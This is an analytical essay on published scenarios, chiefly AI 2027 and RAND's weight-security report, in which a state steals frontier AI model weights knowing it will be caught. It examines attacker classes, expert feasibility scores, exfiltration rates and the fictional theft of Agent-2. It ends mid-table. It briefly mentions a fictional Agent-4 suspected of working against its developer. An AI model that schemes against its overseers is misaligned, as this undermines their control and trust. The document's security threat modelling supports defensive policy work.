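# Scenarios in which a state steals frontier AI weights knowing it will be detected

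## What it means to steal model weights and accept being caught

In several published scenarios about the future of artificial intelligence, one state, usually China, steals a leading AI model from a company in another, usually the United States, and expects the victim to notice. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote a widely read example, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that they call their best guess about the coming years. The thieves take the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Spies normally try to stay unnoticed, because a victim who knows of a theft can tighten security, name the culprit and retaliate. A state that expects to be caught and steals anyway must think the weights are worth those consequences.

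### Model weights, and why a copy stays copied

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by repeatedly running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. The resulting file of weights contains nearly everything they paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, put the cost of training at about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year.

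Whoever holds the file can skip all of that. RAND lists only two other requirements. The first is computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. The second is the architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training, which the holder might be able to infer from the weights.

According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, a stolen weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The paper adds that a good method can improve every later model, which makes some methods more valuable than any single set of weights. Methods are also much easier to steal quietly, because an engineer can memorize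 one, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares one kilobyte of important secrets a month with two terabytes of weights. (Dean calls this a factor of about a million, but his figures give two billion.) Know-how can therefore leak for years without anyone noticing, so the question of accepting detection arises mainly for weights.

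A rival state could want the weights for many purposes, including hacking, but the scenarios focus on using them to speed up AI research. *AI 2027* measures this benefit with an AI R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter. The thief also needs enough chips to run thousands of copies, and the scenario gives China only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026.

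The victim of a weight theft still has the original and has lost only exclusive possession, so there is nothing to take back. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes in its discussion of openly released models that people who hold the weights can run a model on their own machines, which limits anyone else's ability to monitor its use. RAND writes that one and arguably two leading models have already "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Those copies spread across the internet. A state would keep its copy private, but on servers inside its own borders, and the victim would have to destroy every backup to undo the theft. Sabotage could still slow the thief down, and the stolen copy would go out of date as the victim improved its model. The company in *AI 2027* updates its best model daily, so a stolen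 copy starts to go out of date within a day.

### Detection, attribution and response

"Getting caught" can mean any of four events. The victim may detect the theft while the data is still leaving. It may detect the theft minutes or years afterwards. The victim or its government may conclude who did it, which is called attribution. Finally, the government may respond. Any of these can happen late or never.

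Detection can prevent the theft of model weights only if it comes before the copying finishes. In a hypothetical case, an intruder starts copying a laboratory's best model from well-guarded servers at 2:00 a.m. and finishes sending it to a machine abroad at 3:30. An alarm goes off at 3:50, and by 4:00 the staff have cut every outside connection. By Friday investigators have blamed a foreign intelligence service, and three weeks later the government announces sanctions. Everyone at the laboratory reacted well, but the thief has a complete working model. If the alarm had gone off at 2:30, the staff would have cut the connections with a third of the file gone, and the thief would have an incomplete copy that does not run.

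A state that accepts being caught accepts detection only after the copying ends. Until then, it has as much reason as any other thief to avoid setting off an alarm. *AI 2027* calls its theft "smash and grab" and describes it as "fast but non-covert", but the thieves still disguise the transfer while it is under way.

RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, but that figure is a poor guide to how soon a victim would detect the theft of model weights. It describes intruders who want to stay inside a network and often take small amounts at a time, and RAND expects the size of frontier models to make copying easier to spot. Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month. In the main story, the company gets an alert the same morning and tells the White House. Either would be soon enough for the thief to count detection as certain, but could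 be too late for the laboratory.

Governments attribute attacks with varying degrees of confidence, and they do not always announce their conclusions. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So a state could expect the victim to notice the theft and still hope that the culprit would remain in doubt, or that the victim would be too embarrassed to speak publicly.

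After a detected theft, tighter security can keep the state from stealing again, while retaliation through sanctions, sabotage or military pressure can harm it immediately. In *AI 2027*, the White House does both, adding military and intelligence staff to the victim company's security team and ordering cyberattacks on China's leading AI company.

### Hidden theft, noisy theft and open force

The planners of a hidden theft mean to keep it secret. If the victim finds out, because an employee looks at the right log or a defector talks, the plan has partly failed, even if the copy is good. The planners of a noisy theft assume from the start that it won't stay secret, and they judge it worthwhile anyway. In a theft by open force, soldiers or armed agents walk in, and the victim knows at once what is happening and usually who is behind it. RAND includes armed break-in and military takeover among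 its 38 methods of attack, though most of its analysis of states assumes that they act secretly.

Only noisy theft fits the scenario in which a state knows it will be detected. Open force carries a far higher risk of war, and it faces a company's guards and a country's army instead of network monitors. Hidden and noisy theft are harder to tell apart because they can leave the same traces. The difference lies in what the planners expected. One test is whether they would have gone ahead had they been certain that the victim would know within a month. Planners who put the chance of detection at 60% and hoped to avoid it could fall on either side, depending on the answer. Behaviour also offers some evidence, since a thief who expects discovery has less reason to protect its access for later use than one who counts on secrecy.

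A state that is willing to be caught stealing weights still has to prepare in secret for a long time. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies are inside the American company for years before an operation that copies the weights in less than two hours. The state can accept detection only during the last stage, because a defender who discovers the preparation can prevent the theft.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

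Most writing on the subject uses terms from RAND, which classifies attacks by the resources behind a single operation. Its five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each have a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures below are upper limits for one operation and exclude what a state has already spent on building its tools and networks.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Matching security level |
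|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
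| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories of attack differ mostly in priority. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, according to RAND, while OC5 covers the few that such a state cares about most. A leader who thought a model would decide the AI race would presumably make stealing it one of those few. Even SL5, the highest security level, offers weak assurance, since RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 attacks.

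Dean's version of the scale, the weights security levels WSL1 to WSL5, requires a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. The time limit suits fast thefts, but a system could pass his test and still lose its weights to someone who leaked them slowly over a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same abbreviation for RAND's original levels, which have no time limit.

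### Scenarios, forecasts and feasibility studies

A scenario describes one path through the future in detail. Even an unlikely scenario can be useful, because writers who name actors and dates have to decide what each side would do next. A forecast gives an event a probability or a date, so later events can show that it was wrong. A feasibility study assesses whether someone could do something if they tried. RAND's scores for attack methods are feasibility assessments. They rate an attempt that an attacker is already making and don't estimate how many states will make one.

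*AI 2027* falls somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. It calls itself "one of many possible futures" but also gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. At publication, 2027 was its single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, with median estimates somewhat later. It warns that the story is much less grounded after 2026 and that events could run up to five times slower or faster. Dean's supplement gives dates and probabilities but takes the story's course as given. His estimate that Washington learns of the theft within a month assumes that China has already stolen the weights, and doesn't measure how likely that theft is.

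### Six assumptions

The case for stealing weights in the knowledge of being caught recurs in much the same form from one account to another. It rests on six claims about the world:

1. Stolen weights greatly speed up the thief's own AI research.
2. Their value falls quickly, as newer models overtake the stolen one.
3. The chance comes once, because the victim tightens security after a theft that it notices.
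4. Better security is about to close the opportunity even if the thief does nothing.
5. The thief can bear the retaliation.
6. No cheaper route gives the same gain.

A reader who gave each of the six claims an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all six are true at about one in four. This is only an illustration, because the claims are not independent (a laboratory that is slow to improve its security may also be slow to react to a theft), and a state might steal even if one claim were false, provided the others were strong enough. If the weights lose value quickly and security is improving, a state has a reason to steal now, but if it will get only one chance, it has a reason to wait for a better model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders face this choice in mid-2026. They can steal the existing model, or wait and risk finding that the company's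 security has become too strong.

There is some evidence from outside the scenarios on how fast stolen weights lose value. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models match American models from six and a half months earlier. If that lead holds, a stolen copy of a public American model would save China roughly half a year, minus the time it took to put the copy to work. An unreleased model might save more.

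Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported in September that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse China-based companies of distilling American models, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. Distillation needs no break-in, so it probably provokes much less retaliation than stealing weights. But it yields an imitation instead of the model itself, and it works only on models that outsiders can query. It would not work on the model that China steals in *AI 2027*, which the company has chosen not to release.

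## Expert judgement: RAND's feasibility scores and security workshop polls

Most claims that a state could steal a frontier model's weights are based on the opinions of security specialists. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) collected many of those opinions and introduced the attacker classes and security levels that the field uses. Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. RAND's experts judged whether particular attack methods would work, while the workshop participants judged whether a theft would happen and how the US government would react. RAND does not forecast a theft that the thief expects the victim to detect, so readers have to infer such a forecast from answers to other questions.

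### How RAND collected its scores

Sella Nevo, who led the study, described it in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team worked on it for more than a year, held interviews and workshops with about 30 experts and reviewed several hundred written sources. The methods chapter lists 32 experts, but the conclusion mentions 31.

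Of the 32, eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six were other senior staff there, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. More than half the group therefore had inside knowledge of the likely victims. The rest were six information security specialists from national security agencies, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The list has no category for people who study how governments decide which operations to approve, although some of the agency specialists probably knew a good deal about it.

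RAND then listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. Most methods made the list because someone had already used them against a real system. RAND also included a method if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that had never become public, which outsiders cannot check.

Experts first estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND then showed them its tentative scores and asked for corrections, and later brought experts together in person to discuss the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. An expert who did not comment on a score may therefore have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject.

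Nevo and colleagues call each score a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The team also discarded estimates that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method that its members had used several times. This is sensible, but it mostly raises the scores, because one known success refutes a claim that a method is impossible, while the failures that might refute a claim that it is easy seldom become known.

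RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which security level, and it treated any method scoring above 1 as something that the matching level should resist. Overrating an attacker leads a security planner to waste some money, but a forecaster who uses the same score will overestimate the likelihood of theft.

### What a score measures

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The definition RAND gave its experts for these percentages was much narrower than the chance that a state would obtain the weights, though they are easy to misread that way.

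The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, with only the security available to everyone. If a method targeted a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence. An AI company with more than the minimum security is therefore a harder target than the scores imply. Dean thought that leading American companies had already reached WSL2 by the end of 2024.

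An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. The score of 5 that Nevo and colleagues give to bribery in OC5 operations therefore means they think bribery would very probably help the attacker, not that four in five bribes would end with the weights stolen.

The scores in the table cannot be converted into an overall probability of a complete theft. Multiplying the scores for an operation with three steps, each scored 4, would give a 22% to 51% chance of success, but this counts some steps twice, because the experts' estimates already take into account the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks that a method depends on. Using a single method's score for the whole theft leaves out any steps that come after that method.

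Each score applies to a single operation, and RAND points out that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If a method works one time in five, five independent attempts have about a 67% chance of at least one success. This argument suits hidden theft, where a failed attempt may go unnoticed, but applies poorly to noisy theft, because the first detected attempt warns the company, which changes its defences before the second.

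RAND's definition of feasibility also includes the attacker's willingness to act. RAND asked for the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would do so if the theft required it, "given the costs, risk, and capacity requirements involved". RAND assumes the operation itself, so willingness here concerns only the choice of method. A low score may therefore mean that a method seldom works, or that attackers who could use it would hold back. A scenario writer who treats a score as the technical chance of success and then lowers it for fear of retaliation counts that fear twice.

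### Armed break-in and military takeover

RAND mentions its assumption that states act secretly when it warns companies in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil. Those companies would have a much harder time protecting their weights. In this passage, RAND contrasts foreign spies with a company's own government, and does not discuss a foreign state that doesn't mind being detected.

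Two of the 38 methods cover attacks that a state might carry out openly. The table lists Nevo and colleagues' scores for these two and for three quieter methods.

| Method | OC4 score | OC5 score | Chance of success for OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or otherwise winning over an employee | 4 | 5 | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 3 | 5 | Over 80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 4 | 60–80% |
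| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 | 20–40% |

RAND describes an armed break-in as physical entry by better-trained agents who are ready to drug guards or use violence. It "may (aim to) be a covert operation or not", so the score of 4 covers both raids that the attackers hope to hide and raids that they don't. RAND considers the method much riskier than ordinary intrusion, because the sponsor will not want its agents arrested, so events can escalate quickly, and because such well-trained agents are easier to trace to a state. Its only example is a burglary in Chicago, the fourth at that site in two years, in which thieves overpowered a guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. The case shows that data centres can be poorly guarded, but it is weak evidence of what a government would risk to steal a model.

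A military takeover is open to states and a few very large criminal organisations. RAND thinks it would be "not too difficult" for them, since they train people to attack much harder targets, but it expects enormous costs and probably significant retaliation. Its examples are the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint, and the Russian attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Neither resembles a peacetime raid on a company in another great power, because the soldiers in Myanmar were acting inside their own country and the attack in Ukraine came during an invasion that had already provoked most of the retaliation it was going to.

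RAND's scores include the attacker's willingness to use a method, so the chance of success on RAND's definition can't be higher than the chance that the attacker is willing. If an armed break-in has a 60–80% chance of success, there must be at least a 60% chance that a top-priority operation would be willing to use armed agents when it needed to. For military takeover, if we assume for illustration that soldiers who tried would succeed nine times in ten, a score of 2 implies a 22–44% chance of willingness.

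These figures are surprisingly high, and they deserve little weight. RAND reports that its experts gave "very varied responses" about physical attacks and human intelligence but largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Its percentages also describe an arbitrary attacker and an arbitrary target, so they include a government seizing a data centre in its own country, as in Myanmar. RAND did not ask for an estimate for Chinese troops entering an American data centre, which would surely be far lower.

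### What the scores support

A scenario writer can cite Nevo and colleagues for the claim that, in 2024, specialists thought a top-priority state operation would have little trouble with the defences of an ordinary technology company. Twenty of the 38 methods score 5 for OC5, against nine for OC4. The writer can also cite them for a gap between states and everyone else. Nine methods, including both of the violent ones, score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state operation. (RAND gives the number as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, which is a fair indication of how precisely to take the scores.)

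The scores don't estimate how many states will try, and they are no guide to a company at SL3 or SL4, because the experts were imagining one at SL1. They also don't cover a noisy theft over a network, like the one in *AI 2027*. The attackers would get in by the same methods as in a hidden theft, but how fast they could move terabytes out is an open question.

RAND describes a "heated debate" among experts over whether companies should limit the rate at which data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some thought this an extremely useful precaution that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to that work. This disagreement matters more for noisy theft than any single score does, because a strict limit would make a two-hour theft take weeks. The thief would have to stay hidden throughout, so a noisy theft would no longer be possible.

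The table may even be evidence against the idea that a state would knowingly accept detection. A state with twenty methods that each score above 80%, none of which requires open force, has little reason to accept detection just to get into the network. If it has a reason, it has to do with copying the weights, or with a deadline that rules out a slow and careful theft.

The scores are also more than two years old. RAND marked seven entries, including all five that are specific to AI, as liable to change very quickly. One of these is distillation, which RAND scored 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. If American agencies' accusations against China-based companies are right, distillation is now a commercial practice, whereas RAND's experts gave the best-resourced attackers roughly even odds of succeeding at it. The accusations alone do not show how good the imitations are.

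### Disagreement about the most capable attackers

RAND's experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states. At the extremes, some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

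In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that known cases clearly rule out the view that standard industry practice is enough. He thought the opposite view slightly overstated, because countries are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. He saw "huge uncertainty" between these extremes, partly because data is scarce. Defenders see tens of thousands of low-level attacks a year and know roughly what those attackers can do, but they detect few of the most advanced operations.

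If the pessimists are right and nothing stops an OC5 operation, a state can come back whenever it likes, so it has no need to hurry and little need to accept detection. If the optimists are right and good security does keep states out, a state may have only a short time to steal the weights before the company adopts that security, which is when a noisy theft makes most sense. A rushed theft is therefore harder to explain in scenarios where the thief is more capable.

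Nevo's one remark about getting caught concerned OC4 operations, such as attacks on Ukraine's electrical grid or thefts of commercial secrets, which many state-sponsored groups carry out. He said these operations matter to Russia and China, but "it's not that terrible if they get caught". He compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces, and called OC4 operations the "quantity-over-quality version" of what a very capable state does.

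Nevo's account is the closest anyone connected with the study comes to supporting the scenario of a state stealing weights knowing it will be detected. But he says states tolerate exposure in routine work, where each operation is cheap and another group can try again next month. Stealing the best American model would presumably be an OC5 operation, which RAND describes as rare and surrounded by secrecy. The state in these scenarios would have to commit an OC5 budget while caring as little about exposure as it does in routine work. A big enough prize could make exposure worth accepting, but tolerating it in small operations is weak evidence that a state would tolerate it in its largest one.

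Nevo was also asked whether the next generation of models would soon make stolen weights worthless. He said it depends on the thief's purpose. He granted that obsolescence matters for competition between countries, but thought a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. His main worry was misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after the company has built a better one.

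"Years" seems too long for China if its best models trail American ones by about half a year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, unless the stolen model is unreleased or speeds up research a great deal. "Years" fits a country with no frontier developers of its own, which has less reason to worry that the weights will become obsolete and could wait for a good moment to steal them quietly. The pressure to act at once is on a close competitor that wants the weights to speed up its own research, which is a narrower case than the one Nevo had in mind.

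### The workshop polls

The polls behind Dean's supplement come closer to a forecast. Dean says the participants were security professionals, and his captions describe the results with phrases such as "strong consensus". The counts, percentages and dates given here for the two main polls are provisional and less certain than RAND's scores.

In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants (78%) reportedly agreed that a state will most likely steal the weights of a frontier US model before 2030. The 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 89%, but it accounts only for chance in who answered, and the participants were not a random sample of security professionals. People who choose to spend a day on AI security have probably thought harder about the threat than their colleagues and are probably more worried about it. The poll cannot show how much each of these differences affected the result.

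The poll's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. Agreeing that a theft will most likely happen means putting its probability above 50%, so 78% is the share of respondents who thought a theft more likely than not, rather than the probability of a theft. If the 21 who agreed put the chance at 60% and the six who disagreed put it at 10%, the average would be 49%. If the 21 were nearly certain instead, the average would be above 75%. Dean reasonably takes the result as a sign that current security is far from adequate against states, but it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of a theft.

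The question also covers any state and any method, including thefts that nobody ever discovers. A participant who expected Chinese intelligence to copy a model without the company ever finding out would have agreed, as would one who expected a smash and grab. The second expectation supports the scenario of a knowingly detected theft, while the first counts against it.

Ten participants reportedly answered a second set of questions in January 2025, about a theft in 2027. They put the chance that the US government would learn of the theft within a month at 46.9%, and the chance that it would then urgently raise security to SL5 within six months at 32.8%. The decimal places mean nothing with ten people. If the figures are plain averages, one participant changing an answer from 20% to 70% would have moved the result by five points.

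The 46.9% estimate is lower than the scenarios would suggest, since they involve a state that expects to be caught, and Dean expects the government to find out within a month. But the participants were estimating detection for theft in general, so their answer depends on which kinds of theft they had in mind. If the government would learn of 95% of noisy thefts and 20% of hidden ones within a month, for example, an overall figure of 46.9% would imply that about 36% of the thefts they imagined were noisy. Other assumptions would give other shares, and the poll offers no way to choose between them. The question also covers only the first month, and a state could expect to be found out in the third.

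The 32.8% is relevant to the assumption that a thief gets only one opportunity to steal the weights. If it is conditional on the government finding out, the two answers together give a chance of about 15% that the government learns of the theft within a month and then gets the company to SL5 within another six months. A thief who believed that would expect more opportunities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could stop a repeat of the same theft with measures far short of SL5, such as disconnecting the servers that hold the weights from the internet.

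Even a one-in-three chance seems high compared with the other recorded opinions. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy. They thought that reaching SL5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. According to Dean's captions for two other workshop questions, participants also thought that companies would need government assistance to reach SL5, and there was some consensus that it would take more than six months even if the government treated it as a top priority. Some of the ten may have answered the question about SL5 based on whether the government would try, rather than whether it would succeed.

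The experts mostly expected strong security to arrive slowly, with or without a theft. That weakens the case for a noisy theft before the opportunity closes, and it makes a second theft look more feasible. The case for hurrying would then have to rest on more modest security improvements, like the limits on outgoing data that RAND's experts could not agree about.

Dean also reports that answers to a workshop question on espionage gave some indication that American companies are more likely than Chinese ones to have foreign spies on staff. Participants found it plausible that even a closely watched group of 200 employees would include a spy or someone acting under coercion. Nevo made a similar point with arithmetic in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He doubted that any chief executive had 50 employees who could each be trusted, with 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. Even if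 all 50 members of such a group could read the full weights, the chance that none would leak them would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%.

That calculation assumes that the 50 would act independently and that 98% is the right figure, and he offered it to make a point about access. It also suggests that a patient state might not need a noisy theft, since an insider with full access could take the weights for a fraction of the cost and the company might never learn who it was. As companies cut the number of people with full access, this route gets harder, and a state with a deadline has more reason to consider a noisy theft.

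### RAND's ratings for stolen know-how

RAND has since repeated the exercise for the theft of AI methods and know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts and published the results in July 2026, listing 44 methods of attack. Their ratings do not update the 2024 scores, which concern the theft of weights, but they help assess whether a state has an easier way to get the same gain.

The experts in the newer study rated threats from human intelligence, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues gave all five of their human intelligence methods a score of 1 for amateurs. The difference is probably due to the size of what is being stolen, since an amateur can get an engineer talking after a conference presentation but has no way to persuade the engineer to walk out with several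 terabytes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify accidental leaks by employees, in casual conversation or at social events, as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. They do not estimate how often rival states already benefit from such leaks, and they leave judgements about specific adversaries to their readers. But if the ratings are right, a state that wanted only American methods would not need an easily detected operation.

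## The theft of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders want a finished model that can do AI research for them. Quiet espionage has not given them one, though stolen know-how can greatly help a state train better models of its own. China's target is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever laboratory leads the field. DeepCent is its fictional Chinese rival. OpenBrain has Agent-1 in 2026, and China steals the next model, Agent-2.

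### The decision to wait

In early 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster with Agent-1 than they could without it. The executives realise that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the weights, whereas a year earlier the worst they had to fear was a leak of methods. The scenario assumes here that stolen weights greatly speed up the thief's research, but the gain would be smaller than that. Dean estimates that AI already made DeepCent's algorithmic research 1.15 times as fast in December 2025, so raising that multiplier to 1.5 would speed up the research by about 30%. Since the multiplier applies to only half of AI progress, China's overall progress would speed up by about 16%.

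By the middle of the year China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. *AI 2027* explains the six-month estimate in a footnote. China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. The footnote suggests the real gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably built something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

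China's leader makes the country's AI companies pool their research, and the government starts building a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese researchers still fall behind on algorithms because the models that help them are weaker than OpenBrain's. Their spies constantly steal OpenBrain's methods, but this doesn't close the gap. AI 2027 therefore implies that no less drastic step would gain China as much as stealing the weights. A stolen model like Agent-1 can be put to work, while a thief who learns only how OpenBrain trained it still needs the chips to train another.

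That reason is incomplete for Agent-1. OpenBrain releases the model to the public in early 2026, so a Chinese company that got around any access restrictions could use it as an assistant or train its own model on the outputs. The leaders don't discuss either option when they consider a theft.

The intelligence agencies think they can steal the weights, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. This dilemma depends on their having only one chance, on newer models soon surpassing the one they could steal, and on better security soon shutting them out. OpenBrain has moved from SL2 to SL3 since the start of the year.

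They wait, and the story doesn't describe how they decided. Dean's figures suggest they chose well. DeepCent's own multiplier reaches 1.5 by December 2026, the same multiplier Agent-1 gave OpenBrain at the start of that year. Stealing Agent-1 in the summer would therefore have brought China's progress forward by about half a year.

### February 2027

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, where the latest version of Agent-1 only doubled it. OpenBrain has not released Agent-2, so outsiders cannot distill it. Only about 250 people know what it can do, 200 at OpenBrain and 50 in the US government. Several of them are spies, many of whom were coerced, for instance because they have family in China.

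OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February. Defence officials care most about its hacking ability. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can run at once. The President rejects a suggestion to nationalise the company and instead adds security requirements to its defence contract, but these come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders have recognised how important Agent-2 is and order their spies and hackers to take it.

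The thieves use an insider's access to get onto the servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Early that morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and didn't put its spies in the right places.

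The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then 40% of China's AI computing power is in the Tianwan zone, which the Chinese have cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running well on a mixture of lower-quality chips, which takes about a month with Agent-2 doing much of the work.

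### What China gets for it

Dean's supplement gives research multipliers for both companies at intervals through the story, and estimates how much American sabotage slows DeepCent.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's | Slowdown of DeepCent from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 88% | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 2% |
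| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 3% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 40% |

The theft falls between the second and third rows. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 in four months, but OpenBrain's more than doubles in that time, so China's relative position hardly changes. Without the theft, that position would surely have been much worse. If DeepCent had stayed at 1.5 until April, it would have had 30% of OpenBrain's multiplier instead of 80%. Dean doesn't estimate what would have happened without the theft, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

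The benefit also wears off quickly. By August DeepCent is down to 40%, even though its engineers have used the stolen model and trained it further. In the scenario, this is mainly due to a shortage of chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power by then, while OpenBrain alone has 20%.

In calendar time China does better, because its lag shrinks from six months to two, and this drives the rest of the plot. In September OpenBrain's safety staff want to stop using Agent-4, which they suspect of working against the company, and the main argument against them is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause would have been much easier to defend if China had been at least six months behind. Readers might therefore suspect that the theft was included to make the ending tense. AI 2027 says it was written one period at a time, with no particular ending in mind, and then started again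 from the beginning. Even so, readers should be more careful with an event on which so much of the later story depends.

### The retaliation

The scenario assumes that retaliation is bearable by having American cyberattacks achieve little. The isolation of the Tianwan site is one reason they achieve little, and the supplement gives another. Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by the longest task it can complete half the time, with length counted as the hours a team of five top professionals would need. His workshop participants thought that American AI would need an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times on this measure before sabotage could add a month to the American lead within three months. In April 2027, OpenBrain's AI can manage 24-hour tasks and DeepCent's can manage 10-hour tasks, an advantage of 2.4 times, and the advantage reaches 50 times only in December.

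By these numbers, the theft would have been worthwhile even if the sabotage had been much more effective. If December's 40% slowdown had come in April, DeepCent's multiplier would have been 2.4 instead of 4, still well above the 1.5 it had before the theft.

Besides sabotage, the United States could retaliate by restricting China's access to chips, where it could do the most harm. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, China's stock of AI chips doubles in the year to mid-2026, growing by the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip of 2024). About 450,000 of these are smuggled in and another 250,000 are imported legally, so nearly half the growth depends on foreign chips. After losing its most important model to China, the White House would have good reason to cut off both supplies. But the February chapter, which covers the theft, describes no sanctions or public accusation.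 The White House tightens export controls in August, six months after the theft, as part of a wider effort to win the race.

AI 2027 may be right that the response would be this weak. But it describes chips as the main limit on DeepCent's progress and leaves them out of the immediate retaliation, so it may understate how much the theft would hurt China.

The movement of forces around Taiwan is harder to assess. In mid-2026 some Chinese officials are talking about a blockade or an invasion, and in August 2027 the hawks urge action against the island because TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips there. The doves suggest another attempt to steal the weights. Theft is the moderate position in that debate, and leaders who compare it with war will accept a lot of retaliation.

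### Two hours or three months

To move 3 terabytes in two hours, a thief has to send about 417 megabytes (MB) a second. That is a lot for one connection, but OpenBrain's data centre can send around 100,000 MB a second, so the theft uses less than half a percent of its capacity.

After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast outside connections. *AI 2027* states in a footnote that Agent-3 is about 10 TB and that a similar theft would now take more than three months. Sending 10 TB in three months requires about 1.3 MB a second, roughly what a few high-definition video streams use. This table shows how long a theft takes at those two rates and at one in between.

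| Rate at which data leaves | 3 TB file | 8 TB file | 10 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
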